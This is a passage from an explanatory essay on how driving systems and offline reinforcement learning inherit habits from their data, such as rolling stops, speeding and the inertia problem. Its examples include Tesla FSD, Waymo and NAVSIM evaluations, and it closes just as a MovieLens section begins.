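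The same robustness is a problem when the reward is right but the data are biased towards something else. Suppose a designer wanted the hopper to travel backwards, making the negated reward the correct one. ATAC trained on the medium data would still send it forwards, as the data's collectors intended. This is partly because the data presumably contain little backward hopping for any algorithm to learn from.

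A stopping rule could have the same effect in a behaviour log. If a delivery firm stopped recording whenever a van fell behind schedule, a car trained on the log with a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm would avoid falling behind, even if it was rewarded only for full stops at stop signs. Li and colleagues warn that offline reinforcement learning can pick up gender and racial biases from data in this way, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily correct them. Their experiments don't test social biases, but the warning follows from their theorem, whose constraint doesn't depend on the reward.

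More varied data give the reward more influence. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used recordings of a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze. A person compared short clips, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. The resulting policy circled the maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a complete circuit. Mistakes in the reward also have more influence when the data are varied, and Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can hurt performance when good rewards are unavailable.

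### What benchmark scores measure

Researchers often test a learned reward by training an agent with it on D4RL and reporting the agent's score. That score is uninformative if the agent would have scored the same when trained with a reward of zero. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an early version of Shin and colleagues' paper, already described a check that replaces every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward.

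In the 2023 version, only five of 17 tasks reached the researchers' threshold for a substantial loss of performance. On the medium hopper data, training with the average reward gave a return of 1,193, compared with 1,152 for the true reward. But in a medium-sized maze, the return fell from 134.6 with true rewards to 34.5 with zero rewards, which was worse than acting at random. Shin and colleagues point out that the algorithm used here reduces to behaviour cloning when all rewards are zero. That can explain good scores on expert data, but not why the hopper agents in the later experiments did much better than cloning.

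Li and colleagues propose reporting scores with false rewards as a matter of routine, and summarising them as

estimated bias = best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score with a false reward)

The estimate is infinite if an agent trained on even the worst false reward reaches the best possible score. If that score is taken to be 100, the estimate from ATAC's results is about 11.8 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the medium-expert half-cheetah data.

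Later work on learned rewards accounts for this problem. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets on which staying inside the data isn't enough. Existing methods failed to learn many of the tasks properly, even with a large amount of human-style feedback. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, still use D4RL but give scores for zero and true rewards for reference. They found that reward models of differing quality led to similar policies. They also measured how well a reward model predicts the annotator's choices, which is more informative on those tasks.

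## Tesla's driving system and the habits of human drivers

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the driver-assistance system in Tesla's cars. It steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. Nobody outside Tesla can change FSD's training data and retrain it to test where a habit came from, as researchers can with a model on a benchmark. The available evidence comes from recall documents, a public demonstration, road tests and Tesla's own filings. The evidence that FSD learned from human drivers is much stronger for rolling stops than for speeding or running red lights.

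### A rolling stop that engineers wrote

Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs before the company trained the whole system on human driving. In October 2020 it sent a limited group of early users an update with a function called "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla described the function to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in the agency's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

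The car stopped fully unless seven conditions held. The function had to be on in the settings, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be already travelling below 5.6 miles per hour. The system had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

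These conditions closely resemble the custom Feest observed in Berkeley, where drivers rolled slowly through empty junctions and mostly stopped for cross traffic. However, engineers wrote the conditions down, chose the numbers and added a setting to control the function. They may well have had ordinary drivers in mind, but the rolling stop was a design decision, and the software didn't learn it from recordings.

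After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the rolling-stop function with a software update. Tesla knew of no related collisions or injuries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Stop signs came up again a year later in a recall of 362,758 cars, which Fortune (2023) called the most serious action yet against Tesla. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists four concerns, including how long the car appeared to stay still at some stop signs, particularly when the junction was empty. Another was its speed where limits change, which could depend on the signs it detected or on an offset set by the driver. The report cites possible breaches of "local traffic laws or customs", although the law and the custom conflict at an empty junction. Tesla disagreed with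 NHTSA's analysis but agreed to update the software.

### Version 12 and the 0.5% figure

In August 2023 Musk livestreamed a drive around Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of the software. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had basically none. Tesla had trained the system to mimic human drivers, using video from its customers' cars, and had written no code to make it stop at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign, rolled over the painted line and continued.

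Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, was also in the car. Kothari reports that he said only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* gives a slightly different account, in which Musk put the figure at barely 5% and his companion corrected him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete halt at all stop signs.

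The difference matters because a driver can stop fully at most signs without stopping fully at every one. If every driver had a 59% chance of stopping fully at each sign, independently of the others, and Tesla observed each driver at ten signs, only about 0.5% of drivers would stop fully at all ten. Neither account explains how Tesla counted, so the figure can't safely be used as a base rate.

If 0.5% is the share of approaches, it is far below the 14% that Feest found among cars that met no cross traffic and the 37% in the Omaha log. Part of the gap could come from measurement, because a car's sensors can register a creep of half a mile per hour that a person at the roadside might count as a stop. The Omaha drivers were also older and knew about the cameras. At any of these three rates, a system that copied unselected driving would usually roll rather than stop.

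### Selecting drivers who stop

In 2022, Tesla could comply with the regulator by switching off a function, but Musk described version 12 as having no such function. He said during the demonstration that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. He didn't explain the method in detail, but the natural approach for a system that learns from examples is to make full stops much more common in the training data than they are on the road.

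If the 0.5% figure refers to approaches, a million recorded approaches contain only 5,000 full stops. Asking for recordings of safe trips would hardly help, because a safe arrival is weak evidence of a full stop, so Tesla would have to search for full stops directly.

Feest's drivers were far more likely to stop fully when there was cross traffic than when there was none, so full stops taken from an ordinary log would include a disproportionate number from busy junctions. A car trained on them could learn to stop for other cars but still roll through when the road is clear. Teaching it to stop at an empty junction requires recordings of people who do so. These people may have other distinctive habits, such as pulling away slowly, and the car could learn those too.

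A company can search its customers' recordings for such drivers, or it can pay people to drive as it wants, as Tesla does in Europe. Tesla's *Article 39*, its case for an exemption from European rules, describes a programme called Golden Manual, in which trained operators had driven 1.95 million miles by hand to produce high-quality, labelled examples for the network. Customers' journeys are a behaviour log, but the operators drive to be copied, so their recordings also reflect whatever instructions Tesla gave them.

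Much less is public about how Tesla grades the driving. Musk said in 2023 that data quality was very important and that large amounts of mediocre data don't improve the system. Tesla writes that its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". That could mean lawful driving, smooth driving or driving without crashes, and these standards conflict when a skilled driver rolls gently through an empty junction. The description of Golden Manual doesn't include the operators' instructions on stop signs or speed limits.

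By 2025 the cars mostly stopped at stop signs. Between June and November that year, Tesla tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities. The stop-sign test required a complete stop, and a car passed if the safety driver didn't have to intervene. The cars passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%. This was the second-lowest pass rate among 24 types of test, just above the rate for keeping out of bus lanes. The 191 failures could include rolling stops, missed signs and failures to give way, so it is uncertain how often the cars rolled through.

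Rolling stops fit the test for inheritance well. They are common in ordinary driving data, and version 12 made one in the demonstration even though Tesla was by then training it to stop, so the roll can't have been intended. Musk's account and the later test results suggest that changing the data reduced the behaviour. The evidence for this last step is the weakest, because the demonstration showed only one junction and Tesla changed much else in the system between 2023 and 2025. Comparing two versions that differed only in their stop-sign examples would show whether the data caused the improvement.

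### Speed limits in Europe

The argument over speed began with Europe's approval process. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after examining it for more than a year and a half. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions over 1,000 test runs by the agency. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted the Dutch approval by 10 June. EU-wide approval requires support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

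*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of Tesla's owner's manual, describes two functions that European drivers can use to let the car exceed the speed limit. Speed Offset sets the maximum speed a fixed percentage above the detected limit. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the maximum according to visual cues. In its application, Tesla openly asks for permission to exceed the detected limit in certain cases so that the car can drive at an appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic.

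In a letter dated 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against EU approval unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed speed limits. It argued that letting automated systems speed systematically could undermine both the law and the safety benefits that people expect from automation. Reuters obtained the letter and described it in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). Estonian and Danish officials responded to such concerns by saying that the driver remains responsible. In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, objected on legal grounds in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) and called on the European Commission and member states to reject both speed functions.

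Johanna.be, a Brussels organisation that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested the system over about 400 km of driving in three days in July, mostly on low-speed streets. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* that the car broke the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h segments, where it averaged 44 km/h. It also exceeded the 20 km/h limit on 42% of the residential shared streets tested. Johanna.be cites World Health Organization data showing that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h.

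The group chose these streets because speeding there is most dangerous to pedestrians. Its percentages therefore describe driving on the kind of streets that 30 km/h limits are meant to make safer, not European driving in general.

### Four possible causes of speeding

Human drivers often speed, and FSD learns from human drivers, but the car could also speed for reasons unrelated to its training data. The possible causes predict different patterns:

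| Possible cause | Where the car should speed | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed Offset | Everywhere, up to the same percentage | Set the offset to zero |
| Misread limit | Where the displayed limit is too high | Compare streets with correct and incorrect displays |
| Contextual Max Speed | Where the scene or the traffic suggests a higher speed | Switch the function off |
| Drivers' habits in the data | Where human drivers usually speed | Retrain on drivers who keep to the limit |

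The Brussels results point most clearly to misread speed limits. In most of the 30 km/h zones, the car's screen showed a limit of 50. A car using a limit of 50 can drive at 44 without any offset, but with the correct limit it would need an offset of about 47% to reach that speed.

According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), also a Reuters report, the screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed 50 as the limit in force. FSD uses map data as well as cameras, so the error may come from an out-of-date map or from how the system decides between the two sources, rather than from the camera's reading of the signs.

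Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) found similar confusion when they used FSD on Australian roads for 100 days. They had to intervene more than 90% of the time at speed limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those near schools. In one case the car slowed down for a school zone in the evening, long after lessons had finished. Copying drivers who speed wouldn't explain that mistake. In Tesla's European tests, by contrast, FSD passed 649 out of 652 times in school zones. The roads differed, and the safety drivers' standards for intervening may have too.

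Even if the car in Brussels misread the speed limit, it may have inherited its speed from human drivers. A limit is a maximum, and the car drove on average somewhat below the limit shown on its screen, so something else must have led it to 44. The drivers in its training data are an obvious candidate. If they tend to drive at about that speed on similar streets, the wrong limit would have allowed the car to do the same. This is plausible, but Johanna.be's test can't confirm it.

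Contextual Max Speed could combine design and inheritance in a similar way. Tesla deliberately lets the car exceed the detected limit and has sought permission to do so. How far the car exceeds it depends on how the system interprets the scene. If Tesla trained that part of the system on human driving, the car learned how much to speed from those drivers.

Outside testers could separate the first three causes by setting the offset to zero, driving the same streets with Contextual Max Speed on and then off, and recording the speed limit the car displays. Only Tesla can carry out the fourth check. Until it does, speeding meets the first two requirements for an inherited trait but not the third.

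### Passing cyclists and giving way

Johanna.be also filmed the car trying to overtake cyclists in streets where Belgian law prohibits it. The traffic code, as reproduced in the Belgian police's *De regels van een fietszone* (2025), allows motor vehicles into cycle zones but forbids them to overtake cyclists there.

On most roads, passing a cyclist with enough room is lawful and ordinary. Tesla's description of its tests on roads with many cyclists lists safe overtaking as one of the correct responses, alongside yielding. A network trained mainly on such roads could carry the habit into a Belgian cycle street, even if no driver in its data had broken the law. It could also have learned from Belgian drivers who ignore the ban, or it could have missed the sign. Adding recordings of drivers who wait behind cyclists in cycle streets would help distinguish these explanations, if the system can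 recognise the streets.

Tesla lists the Golden Manual mileage for eight countries, not including Belgium. Those eight account for less than half of the total, so Tesla's operators may have driven in Belgium too. The Belgian authorities had little time to look for the problem themselves. According to Belga News Agency's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads*, tests in the country began only the month before the approval, and the rationale was that a short period was enough to assess how Belgian roads and rules differ from Dutch ones.

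The Belgian testers also found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way before it had to. This could have come from considerate drivers in the data, just as the speeding could have come from impatient ones. Tesla attributes the system's anticipation, smoothness and safe distances to what the network learned from people. But Tesla also tests specifically for giving way, and reports pass rates above 99% at pedestrian crossings and cycle lanes. Engineers who measure a behaviour this closely have probably selected for it, so Tesla may have chosen the courtesy. Johanna.be gave the system credit for this courtesy but concluded that it didn't make up for the speeding and overtaking.

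### Red lights and wrong lanes

Some violations look more like errors than habits. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after collecting 58 reports of incidents that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) involve cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes.

People run red lights too, so the behaviour alone doesn't show where it came from. The details suggest that detection failed in at least some cases. Some drivers complained that the car didn't detect the signal correctly or showed the wrong colour on its screen. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about that place caused the errors, since a general disregard for red lights would presumably show up more widely. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem at that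 junction, but the document doesn't describe the remedy.

In at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have stopped fully at the red light and then driven on. Impatient drivers don't usually run lights this way. A network could still have learned it indirectly from recordings, for example by picking up the wrong cue for when a waiting driver sets off. That would be a mistake in learning from good demonstrations, and selecting drivers more strictly wouldn't necessarily fix it.

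The wrong-lane reports include cars that turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter roads despite wrong-way signs. Human drivers don't commonly do these things. Other reports describe cars going straight from turn-only lanes, which people do more often, so it is a little more plausible that the system learned this from human drivers. NHTSA is examining whether the system detects signals and lane markings properly and whether drivers have time to intervene. It would need access to the training data to find out whether the cars were copying human drivers.

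### Whether a car should match the traffic

Supporters of human-like speeds argue that a car is safer and more predictable when it moves with the vehicles around it. The 2019 study of Los Angeles stop signs made a similar case for human-like stopping. A reviewer at Electrek wrote that no driver wants a robot doing exactly 50 while everyone else does 60. Tesla adds that speed limit detection sometimes fails. A car that obeys a wrongly detected low limit on a fast road becomes an obstacle, which Contextual Max Speed is supposed to prevent.

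Tesla's evidence is an analysis, published in September 2026, of 708 randomly chosen moments from its European test fleet. Excluding those in slow traffic left 680. In 98% of these, the car was travelling at or below the median speed of nearby vehicles going the same way. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

This is decent evidence that the cars don't race past other traffic, but it is little help in estimating how often they speed. Every sample came from a moment when Contextual Max Speed had raised the maximum, the car was already above the detected limit, and at least one other vehicle was ahead or behind. If there was only one other vehicle, its speed was both the median and the fastest. A car also can't stay faster than the one it is following for long, so part of the result is almost unavoidable. The analysis leaves out residential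 streets with no traffic to match, where the case for a higher speed is weakest.

Tesla also points to its crash record. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million km with FSD in Europe, compared with 627 in 1,295.7 million km for people driving Teslas with active safety features. The rate per kilometre was 4.1 times lower with FSD. However, 64% of the FSD distance was on highways, which have fewer collisions, compared with 45% of the manual distance. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers and kept its own collision rate on each type, its overall rate would be about 3.1 times lower than theirs.

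That is still a large difference, though it rests on 12 collisions. Tesla cautions that its fleet comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that they aren't causal estimates. Researchers had earlier said that safety figures Tesla showed to Swedish and Dutch regulators were misleading, according to a Reuters review described in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026). The figures also combine the system's driving with its supervisors' interventions, and don't separate journeys above the speed limit from the rest. Even if FSD reduces collisions overall, it might reduce them further if it kept to the limit.

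The main objection to matching traffic is that it takes account only of other drivers. A pedestrian crossing a 30 km/h street does not benefit when a car does 44 to match the car in front. Legislators set the limit partly for people outside cars, who had no say in how fast drivers normally go. Each car that matches speeding traffic also adds to the traffic that the next car matches, so automation could entrench speeding when it might have reduced it.

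According to InsideEVs, Tesla's answer on Speed Offset is that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. This is reasonable when a driver has knowingly chosen to go 10% over the limit, but less so when the screen shows the wrong limit, because a driver who relies on it may not know there is anything to correct. Johanna.be compared the display to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. The Flemish transport ministry maintained that the driver is fully responsible even when the system makes an error, and described FSD as a learning system that adapts over time.

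EU member states have yet to decide whether to approve the system. Their technical committee did not vote in October; its agenda for the 6th provided only 25 minutes for further discussion, according to *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026). France had rejected the system in its current form in July. Germany's transport minister came out in favour of rapid approval in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 countries, three short of the number required, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). A vote on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, could take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

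Sweden's condition would also provide some of the missing evidence about inheritance. Tesla could disable the two speed functions with an update, much as it disabled the rolling stop in 2022. If the cars then kept to the limit wherever they displayed it correctly, the functions probably caused the speeding there. If they still sped on those streets, the leading explanation would be the habits of the drivers in the training data. Tesla would then have to select for drivers who obey speed limits, as it did for drivers who stop.

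## What research driving logs teach besides driving

People outside Tesla can't retrain FSD, but they can train a model on the driving logs that companies have released for research, and remove one input or one kind of scene at a time. These logs come from particular cars, cities and drivers. nuScenes, a common benchmark for planning, consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026), or about five and a half hours of driving. *TreeIRL* (2025) uses a part of the nuPlan dataset in which expert drivers manually drove a self-driving test car around Las Vegas. Waymo's dataset (Xu, Lin and colleagues, *WOD-E2E*, 2025) mixes manual and autonomous driving, so software produced some of the demonstrations.

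The equipment matters too. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) tests a driving model on Waymo's data after training it on data from a different vehicle with different cameras, which requires converting both the images and the planned paths. The collector's purpose also matters. The makers of nuScenes wanted data for detecting objects, and *NAVSIM* (2024) points out that such datasets favour visual variety over situations where it is hard to decide what to do.

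### A planner without cameras

Researchers usually test a planner on nuScenes by having it predict the car's path over the next three seconds and measuring the average distance from the path the human driver took. The planner never controls the car, so its mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a command to go left, right or straight on. It received no images. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based planners, and with a rule that simply carries on at the current speed:

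| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | Average error | Collisions | Kerb hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Carry on straight | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP stayed closest to the human path. Without data on the car's own motion, both camera-based planners had a higher average error than simply continuing straight.

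Li and colleagues then tampered with VAD's inputs one at a time. Blank images reduced its object-detection score to zero but raised its average error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images intact raised the error to 3.19 metres.

The paper's new kerb measure changes the ranking. Ego-MLP's paths hit the kerb almost twice as often as those of the better UniAD version, so cameras do help planners avoid kerbs, which the usual error measure barely reflects. Improving one measure can also make another worse. An optional step in UniAD that moves the path away from obstacles cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb hits from 1.72% to 7.83%. The kerb measure alone is also unreliable, because a planner that keeps the car still will rarely hit a kerb.

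A low error on nuScenes therefore mainly shows that the recorded driver was easy to predict. Most planners are also given a direction command that, as *NAVSIM* notes, comes from where the human ended up, so it partly reveals the path they have to predict. But removing speed from the inputs isn't an obvious solution, because a planner needs it, if only to judge braking distances.

### Learning the trace of a decision

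A car's speed partly reflects what its driver has already decided, so a model trained to imitate the driver can learn to rely on the speed instead of the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this kind of problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model sees the road and the dashboard, and another sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded braking well. When the models drive, the second brakes for pedestrians, but the first brakes only if the light is already on, and the light stays off because nobody else is pressing the pedal.

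The brake light predicts braking because the same earlier event causes both. For example, a pedestrian made the driver brake, which switched on the light, and the driver is still braking a moment later. This correlation holds throughout the recordings, including the ones engineers set aside for testing. It no longer holds when the model takes over driving, because the light then depends on the model's own actions.

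De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of adding the previous action to models' input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the extra information made models better at predicting the expert's moves but worse at playing. De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier driving experiments in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Models that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than models without them, but covered about half the distance and had roughly twice as many interventions and collisions. The margins of error on the intervention and collision figures are wide.

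The most useful clue to a driver's next action is often the last one. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the log stores two frames per second. In 59 of the 60 frames, the driver's next action is to stay put, so a model that ignores the light and repeats the last action is wrong only once. Once stopped, the model never sets off if it always takes the most common action. If it samples from the learned probabilities instead, it sets off after 30 seconds on average, whatever the colour of the light.

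*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) measured this "inertia problem" in CARLA, a driving simulator. The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian and always obeyed the rules, so the models can't have picked up the habit from a hesitant driver. The researchers trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of the program's driving. They counted an inertia failure when a car stood still for at least eight seconds before its time ran out.

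These failures became more common as the data grew, and ten hours of data gave the best results in most conditions. The researchers explain that variety grows too slowly compared with the most common behaviour. The habit changed with the data, which comes close to establishing that it was inherited, but the researchers varied the amount of data, not the share of it in which the car was waiting.

To fix this, they made the network predict the car's speed as well as its controls, so that it had to learn visual cues such as traffic lights and free space. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) added an explicit stop-or-go signal,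 which helped a great deal but left a few failures.

Researchers disagree about what causes the habit. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes it to covariate shift, in which a policy drifts into situations unlike the recorded ones, and proposes measuring and adjusting for that shift. Researchers who favor a causal explanation put priority on finding out which inputs drivers actually respond to. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved under either explanation and notes that no fix has been shown to transfer from one case to another. It also describes a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the training problem, so more data can't remove the shortcut.

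Current systems use partial fixes. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen et al., 2025) withheld the car's past motion and the direction command during the first stage of training, so that the model had to learn from images, and restored the past motion later. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) recorded where demonstrators looked and trained the model to attend to the same places. In CARLA, its improvement over plain cloning was about 76% larger than that of rival methods. But this method also adds the demonstrators' looking habits to the training data, including any tendency to overlook things.

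### Whether the recorded driver is the right standard

Measuring distance from the human path assumes that the human drove well and that there was only one good way to drive. Waymo's dataset allows for flawed human driving and for more than one good path. Xu and colleagues selected 4,021 segments showing the kinds of rare situations that make up less than 0.03% of the company's driving. For one critical moment in each validation scene, a prediction model generated up to 64 possible paths. Trained raters chose three of these and scored them from 0 to 10, deducting two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

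The metric compares a planner's path with three rated paths. The planner earns a rated path's full score if it stays within a set tolerance of that path, and the score falls exponentially outside the tolerance. It receives the highest of the three results, or 4 if all three are lower. Rowe and colleagues found that the recorded drives average 8.13 on this scale. Their imitation model averaged 8.12, so by this measure it could gain almost nothing by copying the log more accurately.

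We can't tell from the published averages how often raters preferred another path to the recorded one, but we can calculate a rough bound. A drive can lose at most six points in a scene, so an average loss of 1.87 means that the recorded drive scored below 10 in at least 31% of scenes, if each type of situation counts equally. A score below 10 doesn't always mean that raters preferred another path, because in some scenes the best rated path also scored below 10. The raters also judged three generated paths rather than the recording, so a good recorded drive can lose points for being unlike all of them.

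How closely a model matches the recorded path is a poor guide to its rater score. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two. WayNet was among the best at matching the recorded path but had a much lower rater score than most.

The rater score also has weaknesses. If the best rated path approaches a stop sign at 5 metres per second and comes to a full stop, the tolerance along the road is 2.75 metres after three seconds and almost 5 metres after five. A car that creeps over the line without stopping can stay within both limits and get the same score. Raters were also told to choose a moment when the recorded car had already started to react. A planner that receives the car's past motion may therefore pick up early signs of the decision, much as it could from the brake light.

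*NAVSIM*, which uses nuPlan recordings, scores planners and humans by the same formula. It simulates each path for four seconds and calculates

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe time gap + 2 × comfort) / 12

According to *TerraTransfer++* (2026), human drivers score 94.8 out of 100. They get full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, and 99.9 for comfort, but only 87.5 for progress. Slow progress explains nearly all of the shortfall. The formula compares a driver's progress with how far a rule-based planner could have gone safely, so an unhurried driver loses points. It has no term for running a red light, so doing that does not lower the score.

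In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added traffic lights to the second version of the benchmark. However, they waive the penalty for any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. The waiver is meant to excuse labelling errors and sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, but it would also excuse a planner for running a red light if the recorded driver had run it too.

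*WorldOcc* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.69 out of 1 for recorded nuPlan drives replayed under a similar set of rules. Some of the shortfall may come from the simulation or the labels, so the score doesn't measure how often people break the law.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) proposes reporting two scores, one for rules that don't depend on the log and one for imitation. In a scene with 290 vehicles, its planner chose a different gap in the traffic than the human driver did. Its score on the independent rules rose by 0.4 percentage points, while its score on the rules tied to the log fell by 15. A single combined score would have made a slightly safer choice look much worse. But the two are difficult to separate completely. For example, nuPlan's comfort limits come from the accelerations of its own expert drivers.

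### What each remedy adds

Rebalancing removes the easy scenes. Before filtering, a rule that holds speed and direction constant scored 79% on *NAVSIM*'s formula, compared with 91% for humans. To stop this rule from scoring well, the researchers deleted scenes where it scored above 80%. They also deleted scenes where the human scored below 80%. The rule's score fell to 22%, and the human score rose to 95%. However, the second deletion removed driving that was bad by the formula's standards, along with faulty labels. The human drivers in the filtered data therefore agree with the formula partly because the researchers removed scenes where they didn't.

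Rowe and colleagues' model scored higher when trained on both Waymo's rare situations and ordinary Japanese driving (8.12) than on the rare situations alone (7.95) or the ordinary driving alone (7.74). Developers who generate their own examples also have to choose which ones to keep. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) has eight planners drive through 23,200 scenarios and keeps only drives that obey the relevant sign. It then ranks many of them by a formula that gives speed priority over comfort.

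Researchers use simulated errors to train or test planners on recovering from situations that the recorded drivers never got into. Cao and colleagues test planners on camera images generated from starting points up to two metres to either side of the human driver's position. Across 83 planners, scores on this test explained 80% of the variation in results from a full interactive simulation, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. *SimScale* (2025) uses simulated data for training, and raised three planners' scores on the same test by 15% to 24%.

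A log contains no human response to a simulated error, so the designers have to decide what a good recovery is. For the strongest planner in *SimScale*, the added data improved road-keeping on the original scenes from 94.9 to 97.6 but reduced progress from 76.1 to 71.5. Nobody asked passengers about that trade, which some would prefer and others wouldn't.

Reinforcement learning replaces or supplements the log with an explicit reward. Rowe and colleagues used the rater score as the reward on fewer than 500 scenes, which raised their model's test score from 7.91 to 7.99. Xu and colleagues report a smaller gain for AutoVLA, a model rewarded for staying close to the recorded path. They attribute the difference to the reward, although the two models also had different training data. Using the rater score means accepting how the raters weigh one fault against another. Unless a rater uses discretion,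 an illegal manoeuvre loses two points, the same as one case of needless braking plus one of inefficiency.

Designers can write the rules into the reward instead. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) did this with parts of the UK Highway Code. Violations fell to nearly zero in one case and levelled off between 10% and 35% in another, with frequent relapses. Anything the designers leave out stays unprotected. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) added traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans only after its designers noticed problems that the existing *NAVSIM* score didn't fully cover.

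*DriveZero* (2026), by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, moves furthest away from copying human driving. Its teacher model starts from random behaviour and practises in simulations built from nuPlan logs. It gains reward for reaching its goals and for six measures of safety, compliance and comfort, and loses reward for serious failures. A second model then learns to produce the teacher's paths from camera images alone. Neither model is trained to match a human path, but the logs still supply the scenes, and the teacher's goals are places the recorded driver later reached.

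The camera model scored 95.3 on *NAVSIM*, above the human drivers' 94.8, after the team added simulated training data. The comparison favours the model, because part of it learns to rank its own paths by the kind of score the benchmark uses. An earlier version matched the human score of 94.8. According to the breakdown in *TerraTransfer++*, it made more progress than the human drivers (93.1 against 87.5) but did worse at avoiding collisions (99.0 against 100) and keeping a safe time gap (96.0 against 100).

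## MovieLens: film ratings shaped by the site that collected them

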